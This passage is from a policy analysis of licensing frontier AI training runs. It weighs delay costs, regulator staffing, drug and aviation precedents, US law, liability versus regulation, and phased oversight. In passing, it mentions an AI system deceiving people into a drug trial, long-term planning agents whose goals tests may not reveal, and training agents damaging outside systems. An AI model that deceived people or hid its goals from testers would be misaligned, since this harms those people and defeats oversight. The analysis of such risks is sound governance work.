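N is the number of chips and p is the hourly rental price per chip. The review takes R days, and the developer applies L days before the chips are ready. u is the share of the chips' rental value that the developer can recover while waiting for the review to finish, for example by running trial models or serving customers.

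| When the developer applies | Value recovered from other work | Cost of a 30-day review |
|---|---|---|
| The day the chips are ready | None | $144 million |
| 20 days earlier | None | $48 million |
| 20 days earlier | 60 percent | $19 million |
| At least 30 days earlier | Any | Nothing |

The last row is a little optimistic, since the final trial runs may change the plan a week before the start. The authority could review the main plan early and the late changes in a short supplement. Changes during the run could cause more delay. If a developer needs permission for six changes, and the run stops for five days each time, it loses another 30 days, and applying early would not prevent this. The authority should answer such requests within a day or two and let the run continue under the old terms until it does.

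Delay also affects competition. Daniel Castro, in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* (May 2026), points out that developers often measure development cycles in months and that timing matters in a global market. He opposes government approval of releases, so not all his objections apply to training, but this one does. A company that starts a new model every four months will start 15 in five years, or 12 if each cycle takes a month longer. It can avoid most of that loss by preparing the next application while the current model trains.

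The remaining delay is worthwhile only if the licence prevents enough harm. A delay that costs $144 million breaks even if it lowers the chance of a $10 billion disaster by 1.44 percentage points, or of a $1 trillion disaster by about 0.014 percentage points. Nobody can estimate these reductions in risk with much confidence, which is probably why people who agree about the price of chips still disagree about licensing.

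### Who would judge the plans

The length of a review depends on how many qualified people the authority has. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) expects only a few companies to be capable of frontier training runs, and each to do one or two a year. A more cautious planner might allow for eight companies with three applications each, or 24 a year. Each review might need 14 people: two chip specialists, three for data, three for training methods, three for security, two for biology and cyberattacks, and a lawyer. If each person works 44 weeks a year, a rough staffing plan looks like this:

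| Work | Assumption | Full-time staff |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing applications | 14 people for four weeks each | 31 |
| Inspecting runs | Four people for 21 weeks each | 46 |
| Approving changes | Six per project, at two person-weeks each | 7 |
| Developing tests and standards | Fixed team | 30 |
| Law, security and administration | Fixed team | 20 |

The authority's 134 staff would cost about $54 million a year at $400,000 each, including salaries, offices and computing. Leaving the 100,000 chips idle for 11 days would cost the same. A fee of a little over $2 million per application would fund the whole authority.

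However, applications may not arrive evenly. If four companies apply in the same month, the authority would need 56 reviewers but has 31. Making one large developer wait an extra month could cost more than twice the authority's annual budget, so it makes sense to employ more reviewers than the average workload requires.

Staffing a regulator would be harder than funding it. Smith notes that machine learning expertise is concentrated in industry and academia, and suggests that speed may be a regulator's most important attribute. He considers the Commerce Department, which has experience with export controls, and the Energy Department, whose national laboratories have large computers and staff used to handling nuclear secrets. He also considers a new agency, which would take longer to set up.

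An authority that lacks experts will end up depending on the companies it regulates, as happened in aviation. The FAA let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. *Certified Safe* praises the FAA's record and reports only two deaths in American commercial aviation between 2010 and 2024, but that figure leaves out both crashes because they happened in Indonesia and Ethiopia.

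### What drugs and aircraft can teach

American drug law offers a precedent for a fast decision. A company that wants to test a new drug on people applies to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and may start 30 days after the agency receives the application, unless the FDA orders it to wait. Because the company doesn't need explicit approval, the rule is closer to a notification requirement with a veto than to a licence.

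A month is enough for the FDA partly because it already has results from animal tests, and because the first human trials usually involve small doses and few people. If someone becomes ill, the doctors can stop the trial. A developer's small trial models resemble the animal tests, but they are a poor guide to the dangerous abilities of a large model. A thief can also copy and use a model that has failed its tests, whereas a failed drug goes unused.

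Congress extended the FDA's deadline for deciding whether a company could sell a drug. *Certified Safe* recounts that a liquid medicine containing a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people in 1937. The law that followed gave the agency 60 days to reject an unsafe drug, and a 1962 law raised the limit to 180 days and required trials of whether drugs work. A legislature that starts with a 30-day review of training plans may likewise need to allow more time as the tests become more demanding.

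As a warning, Castro cites the FAA's safety reviews of new aircraft models, which he says take five to nine years. A wait that long would make a training licence unworkable, but the comparison is misleading because the manufacturer spends much of that time designing, building and flying the aircraft while the FAA works alongside it. The agency also evaluates real prototypes, and engineers can calculate how much load a wing will bear. An airliner may sell for decades, so its maker can tolerate a long process, whereas a frontier model may be out of date within a year.

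Carpenter and Ezell (2024) give the most careful analysis of the drug comparison in *An FDA for AI?*. They define approval regulation as a system in which a regulator requires tests and uses the results to decide whether a company may take the next step. The regulator's veto strengthens the testing, because a company tests more thoroughly when a doubtful result could block its product. Most of the cost comes from the experiments rather than the agency's decision.

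They list several conditions that make this work for drugs, and ask how far frontier AI meets them.

| Condition | Drugs | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| A clear thing to regulate | A molecule | A model that customers can fine-tune or connect to new tools |
| Known companies | A sponsor takes responsibility for each application | The leading developers are known, but cheaper training could add many more |
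| Tests that measure the risk | Researchers know many of the likely harms, such as liver damage, and have large samples | There are no established indicators of catastrophic risk, and some harms may be ones nobody has imagined |
| Visible testing | The regulator knows which trials are under way | Developers do most tests privately and document them unevenly |
| Visible development | Insurers and prescription rules make secret sales difficult | Cloud companies can notice large runs, but may miss small or foreign ones |
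| Supporting institutions | A manageable number of companies, plus doctors and hospitals with professional standards | Few leading companies, and professions that are still forming |

A training licence would improve some of these conditions, because a planned run with a fixed site, dates and FLOP total is a clearer thing to regulate than a model that changes after release. But before training there is no model to test, so a training licence barely counts as approval regulation under Carpenter and Ezell's definition, unless the trial runs count as tests.

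They consider the greatest obstacles to be the lack of good risk indicators and the difficulty of enforcing the rules. Even the FDA has trouble with enforcement. For drugs approved in 2008, companies had completed only 26 of 85 promised follow-up studies five years later. An AI authority should therefore require the most important precautions before training starts, while the developer still needs a licence. It would also have some influence afterwards, because a company that will soon need another licence has a reason to keep its promises.

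Carpenter and Ezell do not conclude that approval regulation is impossible for AI. When American drug regulation began in 1906, regulators could act only after a drug was on sale. Approval requirements came later, once scientists had better tests. Reporting rules could give AI regulators similar experience, but Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that the worst harm might happen before anyone has learned enough to prevent it.

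Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024), in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, are more sceptical. They examine whether companies could comply with disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing requirements, and whether compliance would reduce the harm. Stanford HAI's summary of the work, *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, warns that licensing may be infeasible because it needs a dedicated agency and clear criteria that would take months or years to establish. At worst, licensing could burden poorer organisations, impede useful safety research and give a few rich companies even more of the market.

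Guha and colleagues use the example of biological weapons to show how a rule can fail to prevent the harm it is meant to address. They found pointers on Wikipedia for causing a pandemic that were substantially similar to the ones students had obtained from chatbots in a widely reported 2023 exercise. If dangerous knowledge is already public, controls on laboratories and suppliers of raw materials may do more good than controls on models. The comparison is too old to tell us much about the models of 2026, but a licensing authority should still be able to name the harm that each condition prevents.

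### Small firms and established companies

High thresholds exempt most companies from licensing. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) argues that duties should be proportionate to risk, so that companies can afford to comply and keep innovating. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* says that compliance would cost a frontier developer only a small fraction of what it spends on development.

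This is convincing for the largest companies. If an application costs $5 million in staff time, lawyers and audits, it adds 2.4 percent to the example project's chip bill of about $208 million. But a start-up that matches the project two years later with 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP would spend about $18 million on chips, so the same application would add 28 percent. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) describes how heavy compliance costs can entrench established companies because only they can afford to comply.

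Delay has a similar effect. While waiting for a licence, a large company can use its chips to serve customers, but a start-up without customers may have to pay for idle chips. Investors may also refuse to pay for chips until the licence arrives. Requiring only advance notice below 10²⁶ FLOP would spare the start-up in the example most of these costs, but it would not help a new company that wants its first model to be at the frontier.

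*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* suggests stricter requirements for more capable models, free compliance software, grants for academic and non-profit developers, and regulatory sandboxes, in which start-ups can experiment under supervision. Sandboxes don't suit the most dangerous projects, since a stolen model does as much damage whether a small company or a large one trained it. For those projects, the government would do better to pay part of a small developer's security costs than to relax the standard.

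Established companies can also influence the rules by lobbying, hiring former officials and helping to write the technical definitions. Suppose the authority requires a type of security certificate that only three companies' data centres hold. This seemingly neutral rule would force every competitor to rent from one of the three or spend a year getting certified. Special conditions for unusual architectures can also favour established companies, because newcomers are more likely to depend on an unusual idea. It is safer to specify the result, such as a limit on how fast data can leave the building, and let each company decide how to achieve it.

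A ban on officials joining AI companies for two years after they leave would reduce another kind of influence. The ban would also make it harder for the authority to hire the 134 people it needs, unless it paid them well.

Carpenter and Ezell suggest that approval regulation may work best when a few companies dominate an industry, because the regulator can keep track of them. But critics of licensing fear that kind of industry. Drafters can reduce this conflict by making licenses cheap to apply for, but they probably can't remove it.

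The effect on innovation is harder to measure than the effect on competition. A developer that must file a plan and ask before changing it will probably try fewer risky ideas, and some of the ideas it drops would have been good. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British regulation, argues that most of the economic gains from AI will come from using it rather than developing it, so a government that wants growth should mainly help people adopt it. That partly answers the concern, because a training licence leaves a hospital or an accountancy firm free to use any model on the market. But those users would wait longer for better models, and some of the best uses may depend on those models.

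### Training abroad or in secret

A company could also avoid a licence by training in another country. *From Turing to Tomorrow* argues that the limited size of the British market leaves the UK open to this. The United States is better placed because many leading developers and their data centres are already there. A 30-day delay on the example project's 30,000 chips costs at most $43 million, which is hardly enough to make a company abandon an existing site but could affect where it builds the next one.

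A law that covers only training within a country gives companies a reason to leave. The government could reduce this incentive by requiring developers to show that any covered model on sale there was trained under equivalent conditions, wherever they trained it. That would work for hosted models but not for weights published abroad. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* suggests making access to the newest chips depend on taking part in the scheme, which would be harder to avoid while a few countries control the supply.

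Countries sometimes adopt stricter rules instead of competing to weaken them. Carpenter and Ezell note that Europe once had looser standards for new drugs than the United States, but moved towards the American approach, and many observers now consider its rules stricter than the American ones. One likely reason is that drug companies that wanted to sell in America had to run the required trials anyway. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* argues that a common baseline among the United States, the EU and a third major jurisdiction would do much to deter companies from shopping for lenient rules.

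In *Regulating AI Development*, a Hoover Institution paper, Koonin (2026) doubts that governments would keep such an agreement. AI brings military as well as economic advantages, so a country that accepts limits risks falling behind one that cheats. Its own citizens would also object to giving up better medicine and faster research. He concludes that domestic rules can make companies more transparent and accountable but cannot restrain AI development worldwide. Castro makes a similar argument about foreign competitors, which applies more strongly to training than to release. A government can regulate what a foreign company sells to its citizens, but it has little control over what that company trains at home.

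Koonin is less persuasive about secrecy. He says that an outside observer could not distinguish training a 70-billion-parameter model on a rented cluster from forecasting the weather. Training such a model on 15 trillion tokens would take about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below every threshold proposed for a training licence. The example project is about 24 times larger, so it would be much harder to hide from a domestic authority. His argument will get stronger as smaller runs produce more capable models.

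*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* also raises the concern that companies will stop just short of the threshold. A scheme that adds $5 million in costs and a month's delay gives them much more reason to do so than one with a cheap, fast application.

### What American law allows

An American training licence would almost certainly need a new statute. LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* asks whether the government could use its existing powers to track and license frontier development, and answers, in short, "no". The Defense Production Act comes closest, because it lets the President collect information from industry and allocate scarce materials. In theory, the government could allocate chips only to companies that met its conditions. But no president has used the allocation power since the end of the Cold War, and LawAI calls using it this way unprecedentedly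 aggressive. Export controls generally do not cover openly published software.

Two Supreme Court decisions make it riskier to stretch an old law to cover AI licensing. *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) required clear authorization from Congress before an agency decides a question of great economic or political importance. *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024) told judges to interpret statutes themselves instead of deferring to an agency's reading. In *Governing AI R&D* (2025), Mark and Scher, who favor restricting dangerous AI, think a licensing scheme would certainly raise a question of the kind described in *West Virginia*. They advise Congress to give an agency explicit authority.

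Licensing could also face a challenge under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. Castro compares AI models to publications, which Americans can generally issue without government approval. That argument is weaker before training, because the developer has nothing to publish yet, but training uses code that people write and discuss. In *Bernstein*, a 1990s case about encryption software, the courts treated source code as expression, though the decision did not become binding precedent. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used in training but not the weights, which are instructions to a machine. The Supreme Court has not decided whether it protects either.

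If a court found that training involved protected speech, it would probably treat the licence as a prior restraint, a restriction imposed before anyone speaks. Mark and Scher say the law would need four safeguards: clear standards, a prompt decision, access to a court, and a duty on the government to justify a refusal. The last safeguard could conflict with schemes like the one in *Certified Safe*, which puts the burden of proof on the developer. A statute can still require the developer to supply the evidence, but the government should have to defend its refusal in court.

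The conditions of a licence also matter, because courts are more tolerant of rules that ignore the content of speech. Such a rule must be substantially related to an important government interest, while a rule that singles out a subject must be narrowly tailored to a compelling one. In the example licence, the cap on FLOP, the secure site and the ban on internet access have nothing to do with what the model may say. The filter for virus papers does single out a subject, so it is more open to challenge. The government would have a decent defence, because in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) the Supreme Court upheld a ban on teaching designated terrorist groups how to resolve conflicts peacefully, and did not require proof of an imminent attack. A condition that required politically balanced training data would be much harder to defend.

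Administrative law can delay licensing rules. Mark and Scher calculate that White House review of a proposed rule can take 90 days, public comment usually takes 30 to 60, and review of the final rule can take another 90. That is up to 240 days, not counting the time officials need to write the rule and answer the comments. The Paperwork Reduction Act also applies when an agency puts the same questions to ten or more people or companies. Mark and Scher list steps under that law that take 208 days in total, followed by a final review of about 60 days. The law might apply even if there were only eight licensees, because the regulations presume that questions put to most of an industry reach at least ten people or companies.

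Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt AI regulators from much of this procedure. That would let the authority replace an outdated test quickly, but public comment gives small companies and outside researchers a chance to object before a rule takes effect. A better compromise is to keep the full procedure for the main criteria but let the authority change technical details, such as which biology test to use, within a few weeks and take comments afterwards. The authority would have to explain each change, because courts can still strike down arbitrary rules.

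The statute should also define a licence holder's rights. Revoking a licence on day 73 of the example run would strand about $105 million of computing, and the developer would have a strong claim to notice and a hearing first, at least outside an emergency.

### Keeping the plans secret

A useful application reveals much that a competitor would like to know, including the architecture, the mix of data and the results of trial runs. American freedom of information law exempts trade secrets, and Mark and Scher advise the agency to promise explicitly to use this exemption. Federal employees who disclose trade secrets without authority can also go to prison. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that the government may have to pay compensation if it reveals trade secrets it promised to protect.

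These rules help after a leak, but an authority that holds the plans of every leading developer would be an obvious target for foreign spies. *Certified Safe* recommends strong security for its information and staff. The authority can also collect less, by having officials read the most sensitive files at the developer's offices and keep only their conclusions and a digital fingerprint of each file, which would let them prove later whether the developer had changed it.

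Officials can unintentionally reveal one company's secrets to another. A reviewer who has seen one company's method for filtering data may ask another company why it does not do the same. The authority could assign separate teams to direct competitors, though this would require more staff. It could also have one person check the questions before they are sent.

### Favors and punishments

An official could hurt a company without refusing it a licence. If delay costs the company $4.8 million a day, another round of questions may be enough. The official could also add an expensive condition, leak a damaging detail or approve a favored competitor faster. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* observes that proposals for AI governance rarely consider the regulator as a threat. It adds that a hostile government could take over a reporting system that companies had built voluntarily.

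Castro shares this worry, and asks what would have happened in the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon if the government could easily have delayed all the company's commercial models. Of his objections, this one applies most strongly to licensing before training. Reviewers of a training plan must rely more on judgement than reviewers of a finished model, who have test results that an outsider can check. A refusal before training is also less visible, because the public never learns what the model would have done.

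Government pressure on AI developers is a danger even without a licensing law. The US had no such law when its government influenced two releases in June and July 2026. A statute could limit this pressure if it required officials to act only through the published process, but it could also make the pressure routine by giving them a decision on every project.

The first safeguard against favoritism is to publish specific criteria. A rule limiting a site's outgoing traffic to 10 megabytes a second leaves much less room for favoritism than a rule requiring the project to serve the national interest. The authority should also give written reasons for each refusal, publish how long each company waited, and record every contact with elected officials about an application. With only 24 applications a year, waiting times alone would rarely prove bias, but a company that waited 60 days while its competitors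 waited 20 could ask the authority to explain the difference.

A deadline helps only if the law specifies what happens when the authority misses it. If the project is approved automatically, the government can favor a company by doing nothing, and an understaffed authority will let dangerous projects through by accident. If the project is refused automatically, officials can punish a company by delaying. A reasonable alternative is automatic approval under strict standard conditions: a highly secure site, a cap on FLOP, no internet access for the agents, and regular tests of checkpoints. A developer that wanted looser terms would have to wait for a decision. The authority could pause the deadline only once, to request missing information.

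The same applies to court review. If a company wins its case after six months, its 100,000 chips have sat idle for 180 days, at a cost of up to $864 million, and its competitors have moved ahead. If the court must rule within two weeks, the cost is at most about $67 million. Judges would need their own technical advisers to work that quickly. Without them, they would tend to accept whatever the authority told them. The court should also be able to order the authority to decide, because a company that keeps getting questions instead of a decision has no refusal to appeal.

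## Choosing which oversight points to combine

A government can use several oversight points at once, but each one adds a burden, and two checks against the same danger may achieve little more than one. A drafter choosing among them needs to know when each danger can first cause harm and when anyone could first have evidence of the danger.

### A procedure for each danger

1. Describe the danger narrowly enough to put a date on it. "Unsafe AI" is too vague, but "somebody copies the weights from the training site" will do.
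2. Find the earliest moment at which it could harm people outside the project.
3. Find the earliest moment at which evidence of it could exist. A forecast does not count. Evidence means something people can observe in the model or the run itself, such as a test score or a log entry.
4. If harm can come before the evidence, or at the same time, rely on conditions set beforehand. If the evidence comes first, put a check between the two.

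There must be enough time between when evidence becomes available and when harm could occur for evaluators to test the model and the authority to decide. If the test takes five days and the decision takes two more, the evidence must be available at least a week before harm could occur. If there is more time, evaluators can wait and test a model closer to its final form, though the developer will have spent more by then.

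| Danger | Earliest harm | Earliest evidence | What to use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen weights | When the developer saves the first valuable checkpoint | Tests of that same checkpoint; signs of a theft come later, if at all | Security conditions before training |
| Accidents in training | When agents get tools that can reach outside systems | The agents' first actions with those tools | Isolation before that stage, plus continuous monitoring with an automatic stop |
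| Dangerous skills | When staff or customers start using the model, provided the weights are secure | Checkpoint tests partway through the run | Checkpoint tests, then a release review |
| Misuse after release | The first day of release | A little from attempts to break the safeguards beforehand, but most from real use | Controls built before release, a limited launch, then monitoring |
| Published weights | Soon after publication, and for years afterwards | Tests of the finished model and experience with a hosted version | A strict review before publication, because nobody can recall the copies |

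Only the risks of stolen weights and accidents during training clearly require conditions before training. Controls against misuse must be in place before release, but the developer can build them while testing the finished model. Long-term planning agents would also require conditions before training if Cohen and colleagues are right that tests are unlikely to reveal such an agent's goals.

A legislature could set conditions that apply before training without requiring a licence, by writing a security standard into law and sending inspectors to check on it. A licence adds a delay while an official verifies the precautions before the run may start. The delay is worthwhile when a developer that broke the rule could cause harm before an inspector was likely to notice.

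### Regulation beforehand or liability afterwards

A government could also let developers train what they like and make them pay for any harm. The standard comparison of such liability with regulation is *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), by Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School. It names four factors that determine which works better: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether victims would sue, and what each system costs to run.

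A companion paper, Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), puts the first three into a formula. A company spends x on care, and p(x) is the chance of an accident that does harm h. Society would like it to choose the x that minimises

x + p(x) × h

A company that faces only lawsuits minimises

x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)

Suppose a developer has assets (y) of $50 billion and could cause a $1 trillion disaster, and the chance that victims would sue it successfully (q) is 50 percent. It will act as if the disaster would cost $25 billion, or 2.5 percent of the true figure. If doubling its spending on precautions halves the chance of an accident, the best amount to spend grows with the square root of the harm, so this developer would spend only about 16 percent of what it should.

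Differences in knowledge mostly favour liability over regulation, because the developer knows its own project better than an official does and can fit its precautions to the risk if it expects to pay for accidents. In Shavell's basic model, the regulator has to set one standard for everybody, which is too strict for the safer companies and too lax for the more dangerous ones. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, adds that a regulator must estimate the risk earlier than a jury does and with less evidence, since a jury can look at how a particular system failed. This is a strong objection to refusing a training licence based on a predicted ability. The objection is weaker for security, where a government may know things about foreign spies that a company does not. When Shavell extends his model to a regulator with such private knowledge, regulation can correct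 for companies that underestimate the risk.

Regulation has an advantage for at least the largest harms, because the company responsible may be unable to compensate its victims. Economists call such a company judgment-proof. One remedy is compulsory insurance. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) explains that risk-based premiums make the company pay for expected losses in advance, and that the law has to require the insurance because a judgment-proof company has no reason to buy it. The paper cites evidence from environmental law that such requirements can help. However, insurers have few past disasters from which to calculate a premium for frontier AI.

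Weil's remedy is to punish near misses with punitive damages. In his example, an AI system running a drug trial deceives people into taking part, and 100 of them each suffer $100,000 of harm. The jury also finds that using the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, which is an expected harm of $2 billion. Each victim would receive another $20 million in punitive damages, giving the developer a reason to care about disasters it could never pay for. But these damages are 200 times the ordinary compensation, and Weil acknowledges that courts are reluctant to award such high multiples and usually require proof of malice or recklessness. The idea also fails if the catastrophe comes without a smaller accident first.

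After a large enough catastrophe, there may be nobody left to sue. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) therefore proposes tying the penalty to an earlier event, such as deploying a very advanced system without an independent safety certificate, and making the company set the money aside in advance. In its model of two competing companies, the risk of a disaster that would hurt both equally discourages neither from deploying first, because each would suffer the same loss if the other did. A penalty that falls only on the company responsible does discourage going first. Suppose a system costs $10 billion to deploy and has a 10 percent chance of causing disaster, and the company that deploys first gets 80 percent of the system's value. Without a penalty, a company gains by going first once the system is worth about $18.5 billion. With a $50 billion penalty for disaster,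 the system has to be worth about $27.8 billion. Where training requires a licence, a court can likewise punish a company for training without one before anybody gets hurt.

Many victims could not sue successfully even if the developer had plenty of money. Somebody poisoned by a terrorist may never learn which model helped, and a model stolen by a foreign government can do damage years later. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that courts will be unable to establish causation for autonomous systems unless developers keep thorough records of how they built them. Logs collected by an inspector during training would help establish causation, so monitoring makes liability more effective. Weil accepts that liability has little force where the harm is indirect. For example, if one company publishes its model's weights and a competitor rushes out something dangerous in response, a court is unlikely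 to blame the first company. He also thinks developers may be unable to keep out state hackers, which is a reason for security rules and government help even in a system built mainly on liability.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) instead proposes protecting developers that join a private oversight scheme from lawsuits over users' misuse. They would still be liable for harm from their own use of their models. In Shavell's formula, this sets q to zero for misuse, so the private overseers would have to provide all the deterrence that the threat of lawsuits had provided. A legislature would need to be quite confident that they could do so before adopting the proposal.

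Running costs depend on the number of projects. Officials review every application, while courts act only after something goes wrong, so liability is much cheaper than licensing for thousands of small models. For 24 frontier projects a year, the cost of the reviews is tolerable, and the delay matters more.

Shavell's model generally favours using both regulation and liability. The regulatory standard can then be lower than it would be without liability, because the threat of lawsuits makes the more dangerous companies do more than the standard requires. But if q or y is very low, the threat adds nothing and safety depends on the standard alone. An AI agent that defrauds customers of $100 million is a fair case for liability, because the victims know who they are and the developer can pay. Theft of the weights by a foreign government is close to the opposite case. *Generative AI as Digital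 Media* (2025) quotes the legal scholar Matthew Scherer making the related point that AI systems may be hard to control once they exist, but that does not make it harder to regulate their development beforehand.

### What a licence adds to monitoring

A licence can be worthwhile on its own and still not be worth adding to the checks a government already has. The example below uses invented figures, all in millions of dollars.

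Suppose a project has a 2 percent chance of causing 10,000 of harm, so its expected harm is 200. Of this, 60 comes from theft and accidents before release, and 140 comes after release. The government already monitors training and use, which prevents 30 percent of the harm before release, leaving 42, and half of the harm after release, leaving 70. The remaining expected harm is 112.

The government now considers a training licence. Officials would stop 20 percent of the dangerous projects, which prevents losses of 22.4 per application. The review itself causes a loss of 20, mostly through delay. Officials would also wrongly refuse one in 20 harmless projects, at a loss of 200 each. Since 98 percent of projects are harmless, that adds 0.98 × 0.05 × 200 = 9.8 per application. The licence therefore causes losses of 29.8, which is 7.4 more than it prevents. It would also refuse about 12 harmless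 projects for every dangerous one it stopped.

Without the monitoring, the same licence would have saved 40 and been worth having. It would also be worth having if the possible disaster were larger. With potential harm H, the licence saves

0.2 × 0.56 × 0.02 × H = 0.00224H

where 0.56 is the share of the harm that monitoring leaves. This equals 29.8 when H is about 13,300. If the disaster could cost $1 trillion, the licence would save 2,240 for the same price.

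Now suppose the licence also includes security conditions that halve the remaining harm before release at no extra cost. The refusals reduce harm before release from 42 to 33.6 and harm after release from 70 to 56. The conditions then reduce harm before release to 16.8. The licence now reduces total harm by 39.2, for a net gain of 9.4.

| Scheme | Harm before release | Harm after release | Cost of the licence | Total |
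|---|---|---|---|---|
| No oversight | 60 | 140 | 0 | 200 |
| Monitoring | 42 | 70 | 0 | 112 |
| Monitoring and a licence | 33.6 | 56 | 29.8 | 119.4 |
| Monitoring and a licence with security conditions | 16.8 | 56 | 29.8 | 102.6 |
| Monitoring and the same security under an ordinary rule | 21 | 70 | 0 | 91 |

The table leaves out the cost of monitoring, which is the same in every row except the first. The last row weakens the case for licensing, because an ordinary rule that produced the same security at no cost would be better than a licence. In practice, inspectors cost money, and some developers would start training before they had finished securing the site. With these figures, the licence does better only if the rule would achieve less than about 45 percent of the security benefit. The case for a licence therefore depends heavily on whether developers would follow the same conditions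 without one.

Once the government has paid for the review and imposed the conditions, the value of refusing projects depends on what share of the dangerous ones officials can identify from their plans. If they can identify a fifth, refusals save another 18.2 at a cost of 9.8. If they can identify only a tenth, refusals save 9.1, slightly less than they cost. Forecasts of dangerous abilities are poor enough that a tenth is at least as plausible as a fifth.

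The arithmetic also assumes that the checks fail independently, so that the licence stops 20 percent of the dangerous projects whether or not monitoring would have caught them. Real checks often fail together. If the review board and the inspectors both rely on the developer's biology test, a dangerous model that the test misses will get past both. In the worst case, the only dangerous projects stopped by the licence without security conditions are ones that monitoring would have kept from causing harm anyway, so the licence saves nothing and loses the full 29.8. In the best case, they are all projects that monitoring would have missed, and the licence saves 40 instead of 22.4. An authority can move towards the better case by using different people, tests and sources of information at each oversight point. Isolation and site security also help because they can still work when everybody has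 misjudged the model.

Nobody has measured these rates for a real licensing scheme. A drafter can still use the calculation to find which assumption the decision depends on, and should replace the invented figures as inspections and release reviews produce better ones.

### Adding powers in stages

A government can adopt the system in stages. Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge describes one way to do this in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, which he wrote in 2024 and posted in 2025. Developers would first notify the government of planned frontier runs. Later, they would have to submit a risk assessment before each run, covering expected abilities, security and testing plans, perhaps with outside assessors checking it. Eventually, they might need regulators' approval for particular runs, as is already required for rocket launches and some high-risk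 biology experiments.

Other duties would become stricter alongside this one. Developers would first describe their security and later have to meet a fixed standard. Data centres would first report large computing jobs and might eventually admit inspectors. Developers would share their own test results at first, then accept independent tests, and finally need permission to release the riskiest models.

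Belfield's path gives officials time to learn, and he argues that developers already assess risks when they plan such expensive runs, so sharing the assessment would add little work. But the path may introduce security requirements too late. Belfield reported that no AI company then met the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND, the level at which a site can probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. Because theft can cause harm before evidence appears, a security standard should be among the first duties rather than follow years of reports. Belfield also assumes that progress will keep depending on enormous training runs, and says his proposals would be much less compelling if it did not.

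Officials could instead start with release reviews and add training licences later, as *Certified Safe* suggests. The reviews would let them build up the records they need to judge training plans. Carpenter and Ezell describe something similar in medicine. In some fields, the FDA now approves most or all new drugs based on early measures, such as whether a tumour grows, that stand in for the result that matters. An AI authority could record checkpoint scores for every model it reviews and find out which scores predict dangerous abilities in the finished version. At 24 projects a year, it would have records from 72 projects after three years.

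The drawback of this order is that it delays protection against theft and accidents during training. Carpenter and Ezell also note that vaccines had something like a system of prior approval from 1902, so drug law did not always begin with powers to act after sale.

A sensible order would take something from both paths. The law would start with notification, a security standard, isolation for agents in training, and release reviews. Approval before training would come later, and the power to refuse a project for its predicted abilities would come last, because it depends on the weakest forecasts. Belfield says that the duties should tighten as AI becomes more capable and the risks rise, which leaves a regulator to guess when that has happened. More definite triggers might look like this, though the exact numbers are open to argument:

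| Change | Evidence that would justify it |
|---|---|
| Require a risk assessment before each run | An agent in training or testing damages outside systems, or a finished model passes an agreed level on a test of dangerous skills |
| Require approval of security and isolation before each run | Inspectors find serious faults at more than one site in ten after training has begun, or somebody steals a checkpoint |
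| Allow refusals based on predicted abilities | At least 18 of the last 20 forecasts of dangerous abilities were right, with ranges narrow enough to affect a decision |
| Withdraw the power to refuse such projects | Fewer than 15 of the last 20 forecasts were right |
| Return from approval to notification | About 100 reviews in a row find no serious fault, or tests show that projects of this size no longer produce unusually dangerous models |

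By these standards, the breaches of summer 2026 would already justify mandatory risk assessments.

Evidence for stepping down is harder to interpret. A year without accidents may mean that the licence was unnecessary or that it worked. Counting the serious faults that reviewers find and the developer had missed is more informative. Even then, a year of 24 clean reviews is consistent with a true fault rate of up to about 12 percent. Lowering that limit to 3 percent would take about 100 clean reviews, or roughly four years' worth, which is why the table uses that figure.

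Wrongful refusals are even harder to count, because a refused project never produces a model to test. The authority could license a few borderline projects under very strict security and test how dangerous the resulting models are. If most of them are harmless, it has been refusing too many projects.

Officials may be slow to give up a power even when the evidence is clear. The law could have the approval requirement expire after five years unless the legislature renews it. It could also require the authority to publish, well before the renewal vote, its forecasts, the later test results and the faults its reviewers found. The security standard should not expire with the approval requirement, because the risk of theft does not depend on how well the licensing system has performed.
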